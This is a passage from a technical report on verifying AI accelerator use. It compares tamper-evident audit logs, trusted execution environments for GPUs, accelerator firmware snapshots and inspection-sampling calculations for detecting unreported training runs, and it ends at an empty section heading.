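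Outside parties who receive and compare roots in this way are often called witnesses. Crosby and Wallach assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible and that every root reaches some auditor. Schneier and Kelsey proposed that logging machines record one another's latest hashes, so that rewriting one log would contradict the others. This would add little within a single data centre, where one owner controls all the machines, but could be more useful between competing companies.

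A security chip with a counter that can only increase can also help. If the chip signs each new hash together with the next number, the operator can't get two different hashes signed with the number 4, and a log that jumps from 3 to 5 is visibly missing an entry. This makes it harder for the operator to show different logs to different people, but the verifier must trust the chip's manufacturer.

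### Entries that nobody writes

Suppose the owner bypasses the daemon and trains its own model on accelerators 4–7 after tenant B's job ends at 09:24. At 09:30, the verifier still receives five entries and the hash d63b. The proofs are valid, the witnesses all hold the same root and a hardware counter shows no gap. These methods protect the order and number of entries the daemon wrote, but they can't supply an entry it never wrote. They also preserve false entries, because they don't check whether an entry is true.

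Tenants could catch some omissions. In Crosby and Wallach's design, the clients who submit events ask for membership proofs, so an honest tenant would notice if the operator left out the tenant's job. But nobody outside the company would ask for a proof of the owner's own job, and a customer evading export controls would have no reason to ask for one.

Certificate Transparency deals with omissions by making unlogged certificates less useful. Browsers such as Chrome reject a certificate unless it comes with signed promises from log operators to include it. An ordinary accelerator has no such check and will run whatever the host submits. Unless the hardware rejects unlogged work, the verifier needs evidence from outside the log to find omissions.

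### Protecting the log while the host is still honest

For a verifier who trusts the host's owner but fears a break-in, the exposure window lasts from an event until an intruder can no longer change or delete the event's log entry. Researchers have studied this window in detail for system audit logs, which mainly record system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating-system kernel.

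Sending entries to a separate storage device takes time. HardLog, which uses such a device, protects the entries for 11 types of system call before the calls take effect, but other entries can wait up to 15 milliseconds. Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues found that even a simple attack could alter unprotected entries in about 5 milliseconds (*Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability*, 2023). Their system, OmniLog, pauses every system call until it has copied the entry into memory that the operating system can't reach. A small monitor with higher privileges than the operating system controls this memory and later writes the entries to a protected drive.

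OmniLog has no exposure window, but the program has to wait for each entry. *The HitchHiker's Guide to High-Assurance System Observability Protection with Efficient Permission Switches* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a compromise called HitchHiker, which collects entries in an ordinary buffer. When a timer fires, a monitor withdraws the operating system's access to the whole buffer. Withdrawing access took about 4,500 processor cycles whether the buffer held 4 or 64 kilobytes, whereas copying 64 kilobytes took about 400,000. HitchHiker protected every entry within about 1 millisecond at one setting and within 0.12 milliseconds at the strictest.

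To measure the effect of the delay, Zhang and colleagues staged a break-in that generated 1,407 log entries and took about 12 milliseconds. With a 15-millisecond window, the intruder erased 618 entries on average and sometimes all 1,407. With a 1-millisecond window, the intruder erased at most 35.

| System | When an entry is protected | Average slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Auditd, Linux's standard logger | no protection from a compromised operating system | 29% |
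| HardLog | within 15 ms for most system calls | no comparable figure |
| OmniLog | before the event takes effect | 3.2–3.6% (Gandhi and colleagues); 8% with few log entries and 26% with many (Zhang and colleagues) |
| HitchHiker | within about 1 ms | 1.8% with few log entries, 9.9% with many |

The two papers report different overheads for OmniLog. Gandhi and colleagues recorded only system calls, in entries of roughly 55 to 68 bytes. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt OmniLog to work with their own logger, which also recorded application and network events and produced entries of around 256 bytes. On a slow Arm test board, they measured a slowdown of 52.6% in the worst case, the database Redis. The overhead probably depends heavily on the number and size of the entries a program generates. Veil, a system from 2024, may have similar overhead under heavy load because, according to Zhang and colleagues,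 it copies each entry into isolated memory immediately.

Nitro, the most recent of these systems, detects tampering instead of preventing it. It computes a tag for each entry inside the operating-system kernel and immediately updates the key, so it needs no special hardware. Zhao and colleagues report that it was 2 to 10 times faster than existing systems on real-world programs, and that under heavy load it lost almost no entries while other loggers lost between 31% and 98% of theirs. A log can therefore be missing many entries even when everyone is honest, and if the logger drops entries before tagging them, the tags on the rest will still be valid. OmniLog and HitchHiker avoid such losses by pausing programs when their buffers are full. A mediating daemon could do the same by holding back requests until it had logged them.

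### Would this work for accelerator requests?

As they stand, these systems would not record GPU kernel launches, because a launch normally involves no system call. A mediating daemon would have to create the entries and pass them to the protected buffer. HitchHiker already collects application logs by monitoring writes to log files, so the daemon could write its entries to a log file, provided it batched them.

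The published speeds suggest that the protected buffer could keep up with one GPU. Guardian's timings imply about 110,000 launches per second on a GPU in constant use. OmniLog handled up to 295,000 system calls per second on one processor core while running the database SQLite. In Zhang and colleagues' stress test, HitchHiker logged 177,000 entries per second, compared with 201,000 for the same logger without protection and 99,000 for their version of OmniLog. A server with eight busy GPUs could generate almost 900,000 entries per second, so it would have to spread the logging over several cores. Both OmniLog and HitchHiker give each core its own buffers.

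Delay could be a bigger problem than volume. Creating and protecting one entry took about 5,300 cycles on Gandhi and colleagues' desktop processor, more than half of the roughly 9,000 cycles that a launch took on Guardian's test machine. Doing this for each of OLMoE's 9,300 launches per token would add about 17 milliseconds of work per token on a 3-gigahertz processor. Some of this work could overlap with computation on the GPU, but users might well notice the rest. Protecting entries in batches takes much less time. At 110,000 launches per second, a 1-millisecond batch would contain about 110 entries, so HitchHiker's 4,500-cycle switch would add around 40 cycles per entry, plus the time to create the entry. These are rough estimates from different machines, and a test on a GPU server could give quite different results.

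A batch of 1 millisecond, or even a second, should be short enough for most audits of accelerator use, because training a large model takes weeks and erasing a second of launches would hide almost nothing. The host's own system log needs a shorter window, because an intruder who erased the traces of the break-in could then disable the daemon and run unlogged work for much longer.

Crosby and Wallach's Merkle tree prototype is too slow to log launches individually. It handled 1,750 events per second on one core, or 10,500 when other processors computed the signatures. Newer hardware would be faster, but a simpler solution is to hash all the launches from each second or minute together and add the result to the tree as one entry. Job records are rare enough for each to have its own entry.

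The papers' assumptions about administrators are harder to apply here than their reported speeds. Gandhi and colleagues assume that trustworthy administrators install the monitor and manage the machine, and Zhang and colleagues make a similar assumption. Nitro's first key is in the server's memory from the start. A cloud provider could reasonably use any of these systems to protect its log from a tenant who broke into the host. But if the provider is the suspect, it can install a different monitor or keep the first key. The exposure window then lasts until a hash reaches someone outside the provider's control, however quickly the host protects each entry.

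## Can trusted hardware protect the daemon from the host?

An owner who controls the host can replace the logging daemon or copy its keys. Running the daemon in a TEE should prevent both. In clouds, the TEE is usually an encrypted virtual machine, or confidential VM, built on technology such as AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. When a confidential VM starts, the processor hashes the software loaded into it and can sign this hash, called a measurement, for a remote verifier. The verifier can then tell which daemon is running, and the host can't alter the daemon's memory unnoticed.

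However, running the daemon in a TEE does not stop the host from bypassing the daemon, so the verifier also needs evidence that the accelerator accepts work only through it.

### From the processor's signature to the log

A confidential VM can load its software in stages, with each stage hashing the next before starting it. These hashes go into a measurement register, a tamper-evident record of what the machine has loaded (Gloria Z, 2026, *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*). The register works like the log's own hash chain, but its latest value is held in hardware, where the administrator can't overwrite it. If the daemon is one of the stages, the final value identifies which daemon started.

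The daemon can then create a signing key in its protected memory and include a hash of the public key in the attestation report. The processor signs the report with a key that AMD or Intel has certified. The daemon uses its own key to sign every hash or Merkle root it sends out. A verifier who checks the certificates, the report and the daemon's signature has good reason to believe that the approved daemon produced the log, because the administrator has no copy of the daemon's signing key.

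The host still supplies the daemon's disk and network connection, so it could restart the daemon with an older copy of the log. The verifier would notice only if a newer hash had already left the machine. A daemon in a TEE therefore still needs to send the log's hashes to outside recipients, though the log no longer depends on an honest administrator at the start.

### The GPU's part of the chain

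Nvidia's confidential-computing mode extends a confidential VM's protected area to include a GPU. Gu and colleagues studied an H100 to reconstruct how the GPU proves its identity. The chip derives the key that signs its attestation reports partly from measurements of its firmware. Five certificates link this key to Nvidia, one each for the attestation key, the individual chip, the facility that provisioned it, the GPU model and Nvidia's root authority.

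A checking program inside the confidential VM verifies these certificates. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, in case a compromised driver has supplied a false one, and checks with an Nvidia service that no certificate has been revoked. It then requests the attestation report, which contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. The program compares these hashes with reference values that Nvidia publishes for the driver and firmware versions. If they all match, the user can mark the GPU as ready for work.

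A remote verifier needs evidence from both the CPU and the GPU. *C8s* (2026) describes a system for running clusters of confidential VMs, which uses the CPU as the trust anchor and adds the GPU's evidence to a combined report for each machine. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Analysis of Accelerator TEE Designs*, found no standard process for combining the evidence from the two chips. In the arrangement they describe for Intel TDX and the H100, Intel's attestation service relays the GPU's evidence, so everyone has to trust Intel as well as Nvidia.

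| Link in the chain | What the signature covers |
|---|---|
| CPU maker's certificate | the processor is genuine |
| CPU attestation report | the software measured in the confidential VM, and the daemon's public key |
| Nvidia's certificates | the GPU is genuine |
| GPU attestation report | the GPU's firmware and configuration |
| Daemon's signature | the entries the daemon wrote |

The hardware signatures don't cover models, datasets or GPU kernels that arrive later. The verifier learns about the workload only from what the daemon signs, so the log can be no more accurate than the daemon. The hardware reports also describe the machine only at the time of the check. The same GPU could have run unprotected work an hour earlier and could do so again after a reset.

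### Does the GPU accept work only from the daemon?

During a session, confidential mode largely closes the other routes to the GPU. The GPU and the driver in the confidential VM agree on secret keys, which protect the commands and data that pass between them. A firewall on the GPU also blocks the host from protected memory and most control registers. Gu and colleagues read through the H100's register space from the host and found that turning on confidential mode cut the share of locations returning a non-zero value from 7.94% to 0.02%. They called on Nvidia to explain what the remaining 1,042 locations do.

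The daemon must also be the only program in the confidential VM that can open the GPU. A tenant with administrator rights in the same VM could bypass the daemon, as a host administrator can on an ordinary server. It would be safer to run the daemon in its own confidential VM and have tenants send it requests from outside, as programs do in Guardian.

Gu and colleagues could not fully confirm that the GPU's channels are secure. They found that encryption hides the contents of control messages between the driver and the GPU's firmware but leaves most of the metadata exposed. The GPU may therefore not receive each message exactly once and in order, so a log of the messages could differ from what the GPU did. The team could not assess the CUDA path, which carries GPU kernel launches, because Nvidia's software for it is closed-source.

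The end of a session is a larger problem for completeness. According to Nvidia's *Secure AI Operations Guide* (2025), a GPU in confidential mode won't negotiate new session keys until a reset has wiped it. A daemon could therefore show continuity by exchanging a message with the GPU under the existing keys every few minutes and sending the verifier a signed confirmation. As long as the confirmations continued, the verifier would have good reason to think that nobody had reset the GPU and used it for something else.

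The host can still end a session at any time. Suppose the daemon's sessions with eight GPUs end at 18:00 and new ones begin at 23:00. An unlogged five-hour training run would look the same as a power failure. The verifier can at least see the gap and ask about it, whereas an ordinary host's log could show those five hours as idle time. A GPU that never opened a session would leave no gap, so the verifier also needs a list of the GPUs that exist.

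### What confidential mode costs

Confidential mode hides a tenant's work from the host, so turning it on without a daemon makes the host's log less informative. It also disables some tools that observing agents use. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that tracing through CUPTI, the interface ARGUS relies on, is disabled in this mode. CUDA's timing function can also return negative durations, so the daemon would need another clock.

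Sharing the GPU becomes harder too. Nvidia's guide lists both MPS and MIG as unsupported, so the daemon would have to divide the GPU among tenants itself.

On a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of about 1% to 3% for well-configured inference and 10% to 13% for training. Most of the training slowdown came from encrypting traffic between GPUs. Poorly configured inference was 30% to 40% slower. These figures do not include the overhead of a logging daemon.

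Each launch took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 3.45 without it. OLMoE makes 9,300 launches per token, so the extra 12 microseconds per launch would add about 0.11 seconds per token if the program submitted every launch separately. Programs can avoid most of this delay with a CUDA graph, which records a series of launches once and then submits them together. Asad and Grunseid tested a simulated inference step with 181 launches. Confidential mode made the step take 2.41 times as long when the program submitted the launches one by one, but 1.04 times as long with a graph.

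Graphs would also change the log. The daemon would see one submission instead of 181, so it would have to record the graph's contents when the program created the graph. After that, it would need only a short entry for each run, and the log would be much smaller.

### Where accelerator TEEs put their controls

Nvidia's design is one of many trusted execution environments (TEEs) for accelerators. Wang and colleagues examined 51 such designs and sorted them by the location of the component that controls the protected work.

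| Class | Number of designs | Location of the controls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host-type | 16 | privileged software or firmware on the CPU | Honeycomb, ACAI |
| Accelerator-type | 31 | the accelerator, its board or a separate security device | Nvidia H100 |
| Mixed | 4 | both | Intel TDX Connect |

Host-type designs can often work with existing accelerators, and their privileged software is a natural place to keep a log. Accelerator-type designs can keep control even when the whole host is hostile, but they generally need new hardware or firmware. Few accelerators can currently prove their own state. Of the 44 accelerators used in these designs, 34 had no attestation, and only Huawei, Graphcore and Nvidia had deployed a complete attestation mechanism on a device.

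Some designs authenticate each command separately. Wang and colleagues consider this inadequate for AI, because a host could still add, remove or reorder commands that are individually valid. A log of genuine commands therefore might not describe the computation that took place.

Honeycomb, ACAI and Ascend-CC are designed to protect data and models, and they control different parts of a workload. Their papers do not describe an audit log, but each system could supply some of what a log needs.

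### Honeycomb: checking GPU kernels before they run

*Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) is a system that lets tenants who distrust one another share an AMD GPU. Each application runs in a confidential VM alongside a small security monitor with higher privileges than the VM's operating system. A second monitor sits between the GPU and its driver and tracks which application owns each page of GPU memory.

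When an application loads a GPU kernel, the monitor in its VM analyses the machine code to establish which memory addresses the kernel can reach. In one of Mai and colleagues' examples, a kernel fills a block of memory with a single value, using 128 blocks of 256 threads. Thread *t* of block *b* writes four bytes at address

a = base + 4(256b + t)

Since *b* is at most 127 and *t* is at most 255, the last write begins at *base* + 131,068. The monitor can therefore approve the kernel on the condition that *base* is at least 131,072 bytes below the end of the application's private memory. At each launch it only has to check the value of *base*. Guardian, by contrast, adds instructions that confine every address while the GPU kernel runs. With Honeycomb, the developer still has to add such run-time checks when one memory access depends on the result of another.

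The language models BERT and NanoGPT ran about 2% slower under Honeycomb. Mai and colleagues tested it on a consumer card, the RX 6900 XT, and had not yet enabled SEV-SNP for the virtual machine that contains the GPU driver.

Honeycomb could produce a detailed log because every GPU kernel load and launch already passes through a monitor. The monitor could hash each kernel's code when it is loaded and record the size and arguments of each launch. The entries would identify the code accurately because Honeycomb keeps approved code in memory that the application can't modify. But like Guardian's entries, they would not show what the computation was for.

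The log would be complete only while the machine ran Honeycomb. A verifier can check the identity of the application's VM and the monitors, but neither of the AMD cards in Wang and colleagues' survey supported attestation. If the owner started the server without Honeycomb or moved the card to another machine, the card would run unlogged work, and a verifier could not use attestation from the card to rule this out.

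### ACAI: giving one virtual machine the whole accelerator

*ACAI* (Sridhara, Bertschi and colleagues, 2024) extends Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) to accelerators. CCA assigns each block of memory to one of four "worlds", and the hardware checks every access against that assignment. Confidential VMs run in the "realm" world, whose memory the host's operating system can't access.

To attach an accelerator, the host prepares it and asks Arm's trusted firmware to connect it to a confidential VM. The firmware checks that no other confidential VM has the accelerator, resets it, sets up encryption keys for the connection and requests an attestation report. The firmware layer that manages confidential VMs then adds the accelerator's report to the VM's own. A remote verifier can check both before sending any data. The accelerator stays with that VM until the VM shuts down.

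ACAI ran GPU workloads 43.5% slower on average than a system with no TEE on the CPU or the accelerator. Workloads on FPGAs (chips with reconfigurable circuits) ran 12.1% slower. Both figures are estimates from a simulator and an older Arm board, because no processor with CCA was available. The slowdowns are much larger than Asad and Grunseid's figures for Nvidia GPUs, but the hardware and workloads were too different for a direct comparison.

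By itself, ACAI could produce a log of which VM held which accelerator, and when. The log would accurately identify the VM and the accelerator's firmware, but it would not record what the VM ran. This is because, once the accelerator is attached, the VM sends commands directly to it, and the trusted firmware does not see them.

ACAI would be more useful as a foundation for a mediating daemon. If the confidential VM that owns the accelerator contains only the daemon, ACAI's exclusive ownership rule keeps other software from reaching the accelerator. The daemon would then record the launches, and the firmware would attest that the daemon was the only route to the accelerator. The host can still shut down the VM or restart the machine without ACAI, so the log would again be complete only for the time the accelerator is attached to the VM.

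### Ascend-CC: checking the model and the order of tasks

*ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which the verifier has to trust only the accelerator, not the host. The system uses modified firmware on Huawei's Ascend 910A, a neural network accelerator, to check a model before running it.

The system assumes that one party provides the model and another provides the data. Each shares a secret key with the accelerator, k_M for the model and k_D for the data. Suppose a model consists of three operators, such as a copy, a matrix multiplication and another copy, with binaries B₁, B₂ and B₃. The model provider encrypts the binaries and the weights, and computes a tag for the sequence:

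S = MAC(k_M, B₁, B₂, B₃)

The host loads the encrypted model and tells the data provider where each binary starts in the accelerator's memory. The data provider returns two more tags, one for the list of addresses A and one for the sequence:

P₁ = MAC(k_D, A)

P₂ = MAC(k_D, S)

When the host gives the command to run the model, the accelerator first cuts off the host's access to the model, the data and the queue of tasks. It then reads the addresses in the queue and recomputes P₁. It decrypts the binaries, recomputes S and uses the result to recompute P₂. If the host has added, removed or reordered a task, a tag does not match and the accelerator stops. It decrypts the weights and runs the model only after these checks pass.

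Dhar and colleagues found that the checks generally slowed models in the Llama family by less than 0.1%. GPT-Neo, a much smaller model, was 16% slower with an input of 50 tokens but only 0.91% slower with about 2,000. They left out sharing an accelerator between tenants, arguing that large language models fill its memory, so tenants would have to take turns.

Of the three systems, Ascend-CC could give the most accurate log. For each execution, the firmware could record the tags that protect the weights and the tag S, which covers the operators and their order. Together, these tags would identify the model that ran, which a list of GPU kernels usually can't do.

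However, an outsider could not check these tags without the secret keys. Anyone with the keys can also create a valid tag, so a regulator given k_M still could not tell whether the accelerator or the model provider had made the entry. For an audit log, the accelerator would have to sign its entries with a key that never leaves the chip. It should also record an ordinary hash of the model, because a model's tag changes whenever the key does.

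The guarantee that the log is complete is weaker. If a provider installed different firmware, the parties who set up keys with the accelerator would detect this from its attestation. But if the owner secretly trains its own model, it is both the model provider and the data provider, so nobody else takes part in the setup and could detect the change.

The table compares what each system could log. In every case, the log's integrity would still depend on regularly sending hashes to someone the owner doesn't control.

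| System | What it could log | When the log would be complete | What the entries would describe accurately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daemon in a confidential VM with an Nvidia GPU | each request | during an unbroken session | code and launch sizes |
| Honeycomb | each GPU kernel loaded and launched | while the machine runs Honeycomb | code, arguments and launch sizes |
| ACAI without a daemon | each attachment of an accelerator | while the machine runs ACAI | the VM and the accelerator's firmware |
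| Ascend-CC | each execution of a model | while the accelerator runs the modified firmware | the model and the order of its operators |

### Publishing the permitted daemons

A measurement is useful only if the verifier knows what the measured software does. The operator could publish the daemon's source code and a build process that always produces the same binary. Anyone could then compute the expected measurement and compare it with the one the processor signed.

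Some commercial services also publish the measurements in a transparency log, like the public logs of websites' certificates. Apple does this for each software release of Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests that are too demanding for a user's device. The device encrypts its request only for servers that attest to a listed release. Gloria Z describes a similar pattern at WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil, a company that offers private AI inference. In each case, the user's software checks the server's attestation before opening an encrypted channel to it.

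An operator could still write a dishonest daemon, but to use it with ordinary clients, they would have to list it in the public transparency log, where researchers could find it and keep it as evidence. If everyone sees the same list, the operator also couldn't secretly give one customer a different version. An auditor of accelerator logs could approve particular daemon releases and reject logs signed by any other daemon.

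Gloria Z argues that every part of the deployed software should come from something the public can audit, but AI companies may not want to reveal how they run their models. A separate logging daemon could ease this conflict by letting the company publish the daemon and keep the inference software private. The verifier would then know that the daemon recorded requests as promised, but not necessarily what the private software did with them.

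As with Certificate Transparency, enforcing the transparency log depends on someone who can refuse to cooperate. A user's device can refuse to send requests to an unlisted server, but no outside device is involved when a company trains on its own data. The transparency log therefore limits which daemon can produce an acceptable workload log, but it doesn't limit which software can use the chip.

### When the prover owns the machine

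Researchers have repeatedly broken TEEs. Gu and colleagues cite eight papers on security flaws in AMD's SEV-SNP, published from 2022 to 2025, and four on Intel's TDX, published from 2023 to 2026. Vendors can fix many of these flaws by updating the chip's firmware, and a verifier can reject attestation reports from outdated versions. But this helps only after someone has reported the flaw, and a prover that found one first would have good reason not to report it.

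Physical attacks are harder to defend against. Nvidia's threat model covers an attacker who can watch or change the traffic between the CPU and GPU, but not one who opens the chip package to reach the connections inside. Gu and colleagues note that such attacks are difficult and would probably destroy the chip. That gives a cloud customer some reassurance, but a company or state that owns thousands of GPUs could afford to destroy a few, and could work on them in private for months.

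Researchers also disagree about how much memory encryption matters. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) lists the H100's unencrypted memory as one of its main security problems. Wang and colleagues consider the physical risk minimal for memory stacked inside the chip package, as it is on the H100. They are more worried about memory and connections that are easier to reach, and conclude that 30 of the 51 designs leave some physical route exposed.

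The harm to a log depends on what fails. If only the secrecy of the protected memory fails, the prover might learn a tenant's data, but the entries could still be true. If the daemon's signing key leaks, the prover could sign false entries for that daemon. If the chip's attestation key leaks, the prover could produce a valid report for a daemon that isn't running, and the log would lose integrity, completeness and accuracy. Sampling the entries would not reveal this, because the prover could make all of them consistent. The log alone would then provide almost no deterrence, in Aumann and Lindell's sense, and the verifier would need seals, inspections or measurements from outside the machine.

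The verifier must also trust the manufacturer. A regulator might accept Nvidia's signature, but a state may not want to rely on a chip designed in a rival country, with firmware it can't inspect. Gloria Z thinks the biggest obstacle to using TEEs in AI governance is that hardware is difficult to audit.

### The case for using TEEs anyway

Gloria Z nevertheless argues that TEEs are closer to practical use than the alternatives. Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Tencent already rent out confidential VMs that run ordinary programs. Zero-knowledge proofs, which could show cryptographically which model produced an output without revealing the model, slow inference by several orders of magnitude. The 1% to 3% slowdown that Asad and Grunseid give for TEEs is far easier for a company to accept.

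Vendors have also responded to some of the criticisms. The H100 does not encrypt its own memory or the direct links between GPUs, but according to *Confidential LLM Inference*, Nvidia added both protections in the B100. Wang and colleagues report that AMD plans to build Caliptra, an open-source design for the component that anchors attestation, into future GPUs. That would let outsiders inspect at least the component's design. Manufacturers have also begun to support TDISP, a common standard for attaching accelerators to confidential VMs. These changes should reduce the overhead and some of the risk, but an owner with a laboratory would still be a threat.

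For a regulator who trusts the chip's manufacturer and mainly worries about a provider editing its records, a daemon in a TEE is a large improvement over one on an ordinary host. The provider would have to defeat the hardware, not just replace a program. The TEE would be much weaker as the only safeguard in an agreement between hostile states.

Gloria Z hopes that commercial demand will pay for much of the remaining work, since customers who want private AI services also need reliable attestation. That seems plausible for integrity and software identity. Commercial demand is less likely to help with completeness, because a customer who sends a private request needs to know which software received it, but not what the provider's other GPUs were doing.

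## Can the accelerator's own firmware keep the record?

A daemon can record only the work that the host sends through it, even when a TEE protects the daemon. An accelerator's firmware, the low-level software that manages the chip, runs whatever the host submits. If the firmware kept the record, an owner who sent work around the daemon would still leave evidence of that work.

Shavit worked out a plan of this kind in 2023. Each chip occasionally records a hash of the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) held in its memory, rather than a list of jobs. The owner later has to account for those weights.

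### Snapshots at random times

Developers split a large model's weights across many chips, so each chip holds only a piece, called a shard. Every training step changes the weights, so a shard depends on the run's starting values, its data and the order of the data. A shard can contain millions of numbers, and an unrelated training run is extremely unlikely to produce the same ones.

At every clock cycle, the firmware has a tiny chance of starting a snapshot. When it does, it briefly freezes the chip, sends a copy of the shard ω to the host for the owner to store, and computes

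h = hash(ω)

The firmware can keep h on the chip, in memory that no other software can write to, which suits a data centre with no outside connection. Otherwise, it signs h, sends it to a server the verifier trusts and waits for an acknowledgement before the chip resumes. The verifier can later ask for the weights that produced h, and only the original shard will match. The owner must also supply records of the training run that produced the shard, and the verifier can repeat parts of that run.

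Snapshot times must be random. If the owner knew when the next snapshot was due, that snapshot would show only what the owner chose to leave in memory.

At one snapshot every ten days, the rate in Shavit's examples, a chip would log about 37 hashes a year, or just over a kilobyte. The main drawback is that each snapshot pauses a chip, and the others in a training run may have to wait for it because they work in step. A run on 3,000 chips would have about 300 snapshots a day. If each stopped the whole run for one second, the run would lose about 0.3% of its time. On 100,000 chips, the loss would be about 12%, so very large runs would need to take snapshots less often or coordinate them. Shavit considers letting a central server choose the times, but the owner might then learn of the server's signal before the chip acted on it.

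### Keeping the logging firmware in place

The verifier also needs to know that the chip runs the logging firmware. Secure boot can ensure that it does. As Ruiloba Portilla (2025) explains in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, the manufacturer signs approved firmware with a private key and stores the matching public key in read-only memory on the chip. At startup, the chip refuses to load firmware without a valid signature. For this to guarantee logging, the manufacturer would have to sign only firmware that takes snapshots. According to Shavit, Nvidia used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its GPUs.

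A firmware signature stays valid after a newer version comes out, so without further protection, a chip would still accept firmware that the manufacturer signed before logging became a requirement. Rollback protection prevents this, typically by storing a minimum version number that can only increase. The chip should also attest to its firmware version well before an inspection, because otherwise the inspector would know only that the firmware was up to date that day.

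Many chips also let their owners turn secure boot off. Baker and colleagues therefore look for evidence that the approved firmware was present the whole time. A firmware update could remove the option to turn secure boot off, or a hardware counter could count the clock cycles the chip runs without approved firmware. The verifier could also request attestations at random times, but not from a data centre that is cut off from outside networks.

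For secure boot, the chip only has to stop anyone from overwriting a public key, but for attestation it has to keep a private key secret. Shavit accepts the common view among hardware security specialists that an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat both protections.

Physical inspection is the backup. Most physical attacks damage a chip in ways that are very hard to hide, especially if it has tamper-evident packaging. An inspector would check the serial number to confirm that the owner still has the chip the verifier selected, then read the stored hashes and look for tampering. Owners who didn't want inspectors in their data centres could remove the storage drives from the selected servers and send the servers to a neutral site.

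### How many chips would inspectors have to examine?

Inspectors don't need to examine every chip, because a large training run leaves snapshots on thousands of them. They need to find one chip that either holds such a snapshot or shows signs of tampering. The calculation uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H | size of the training run to catch, in floating-point operations (FLOP) | 10²⁶ |
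| a | FLOP one chip can perform in a day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ |
| C | number of chips the prover owns | 100,000 |
| T | length of the training run | 365 days |
| Tₘ | monitoring period, the time between rounds of inspection | 30 days |
| f | average number of snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| p | chance of detection the verifier wants | 0.9 |
| s | number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period | to be calculated |

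The run needs at least H/(aT) chips, so a randomly chosen chip took part with probability H/(aTC). If snapshots occur at random at rate f, a chip that has been training for one monitoring period holds at least one with probability 1 − e^(−f·Tₘ). The product of these two probabilities is the chance that a single inspection finds evidence. There are T/Tₘ rounds of inspection during the run, and the chance that all of them fail must be no more than 1 − p. This gives

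s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC)) · (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)))] · Tₘ/T

In the example, the run occupies about 3,170 chips, or 3.17% of the total. About 95% of them hold a snapshot after 30 days, so each inspection has a 3.01% chance of success. The formula gives s ≈ 6.2, or about 75 inspections a year. (The caption of Shavit's own table of examples gives T as 30 days, but its numbers match T = 365 and Tₘ = 30, the values used here.)

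The answer depends heavily on the size of the run relative to the number of chips:

| Change to the example | Inspections a year |
|---|---|
| None | 75 |
| Detection probability of 99% | 151 |
| Training run half as large | 152 |
| One snapshot every 100 days | 279 |
| 10 million chips | about 7,600 |

The formula guarantees detection only for runs that continue to 2H operations, because weights from the first H operations aren't evidence of a violation if the owner could have stopped there. A verifier who wants to catch runs of 10²⁶ FLOP should therefore use the row for a run half as large. The formula is conservative about chip speed, since it assumes that the chips always run at full speed. At 40% of full speed, the owner would need two and a half times as many chips to finish in the same time and would be easier to catch.

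Spreading the work differently wouldn't help the owner much. If the owner uses fewer chips for longer, each chip goes through more rounds of inspection, and Shavit found that the chance of detection fell by less than 5% even for a run 100 times as long. Using more chips for a shorter run leaves the expected number of snapshots the same but spreads them over more chips, so inspectors are more likely to find one.

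If several owners each contributed a few chips to one run, inspecting any single owner would be less likely to reveal it. An international verifier could respond by sampling all the world's chips together. Shavit estimated that catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The number of chips has probably passed 10 million by now, since Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023. But the largest training runs have grown too, and catching a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about a tenth as many inspections.

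All these figures hold only if inspectors always recognize a chip whose logging has been disabled. If they noticed only half of these chips, they would need to examine about twice as many chips overall. If the owner could disable logging without leaving a trace, no number of inspections would be enough.

### Certificates for each workload

With snapshots, the owner may have to explain a set of weights months later. Baker and colleagues propose that trusted software check each workload as it runs and that the chip sign a certificate of the result. This software is the firmware and operating system on both the accelerators and their host processors, and secure boot prevents the machines from loading anything else.

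Suppose a company wants to train a model. When it loads the job, it declares that the job is training and says which areas of memory, or which data packets, will hold the weights and training data. It doesn't need to declare the code, because the system software can read the code as it loads.

The system software then compares the declaration with the code and the movement of data. In training, for example, chips regularly pool their results in an operation called all-reduce, and the declared weights should be involved in it. The software could also require the code to have the structure of gradient descent, the standard method of training:

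gᵢ = ∇L(Wᵢ, Xᵢ)

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

Wᵢ stands for the weights at step i, Xᵢ for the batch of data, and L for the loss, which measures the model's error. The gradient gᵢ shows how the loss changes with each weight, and u is a simple rule that turns the gradients into an update. Code that changed the declared weights in any other way would fail the check.

If everything matches, the chip signs a certificate that this code and data produced these weights. A certificate for inference would link an output to a model and an input. The verifier could also do the checking itself. It could run secret tests inside a TEE that reports only whether the workload passed, or have the system software sign a log of the data for later analysis on computers that both sides have secured.

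The certificate has to cover what happens in the chips' memory. Recording only what enters and leaves the cluster would be simpler, but such a record could be complete and still not show that a model had been trained. Baker and colleagues reject the assumption that trained weights will be among the outputs, because weights can be encoded in a file that looks like something else. Training data may not appear among the inputs either, since a cluster can generate its own.

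Certificates could describe workloads more accurately than occasional snapshots, but the verifier would have to trust much more software. Linux has millions of lines of code, and researchers have found more than 1,000 security flaws in it in recent years. Baker and colleagues suggest using a stripped-down operating system and a small hypervisor (the software that keeps virtual machines apart), which can have only tens of thousands of lines. An owner might also withhold a genuine certificate, so each chip would need a way to show how many it had issued.

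### When some chips in a cluster keep no record

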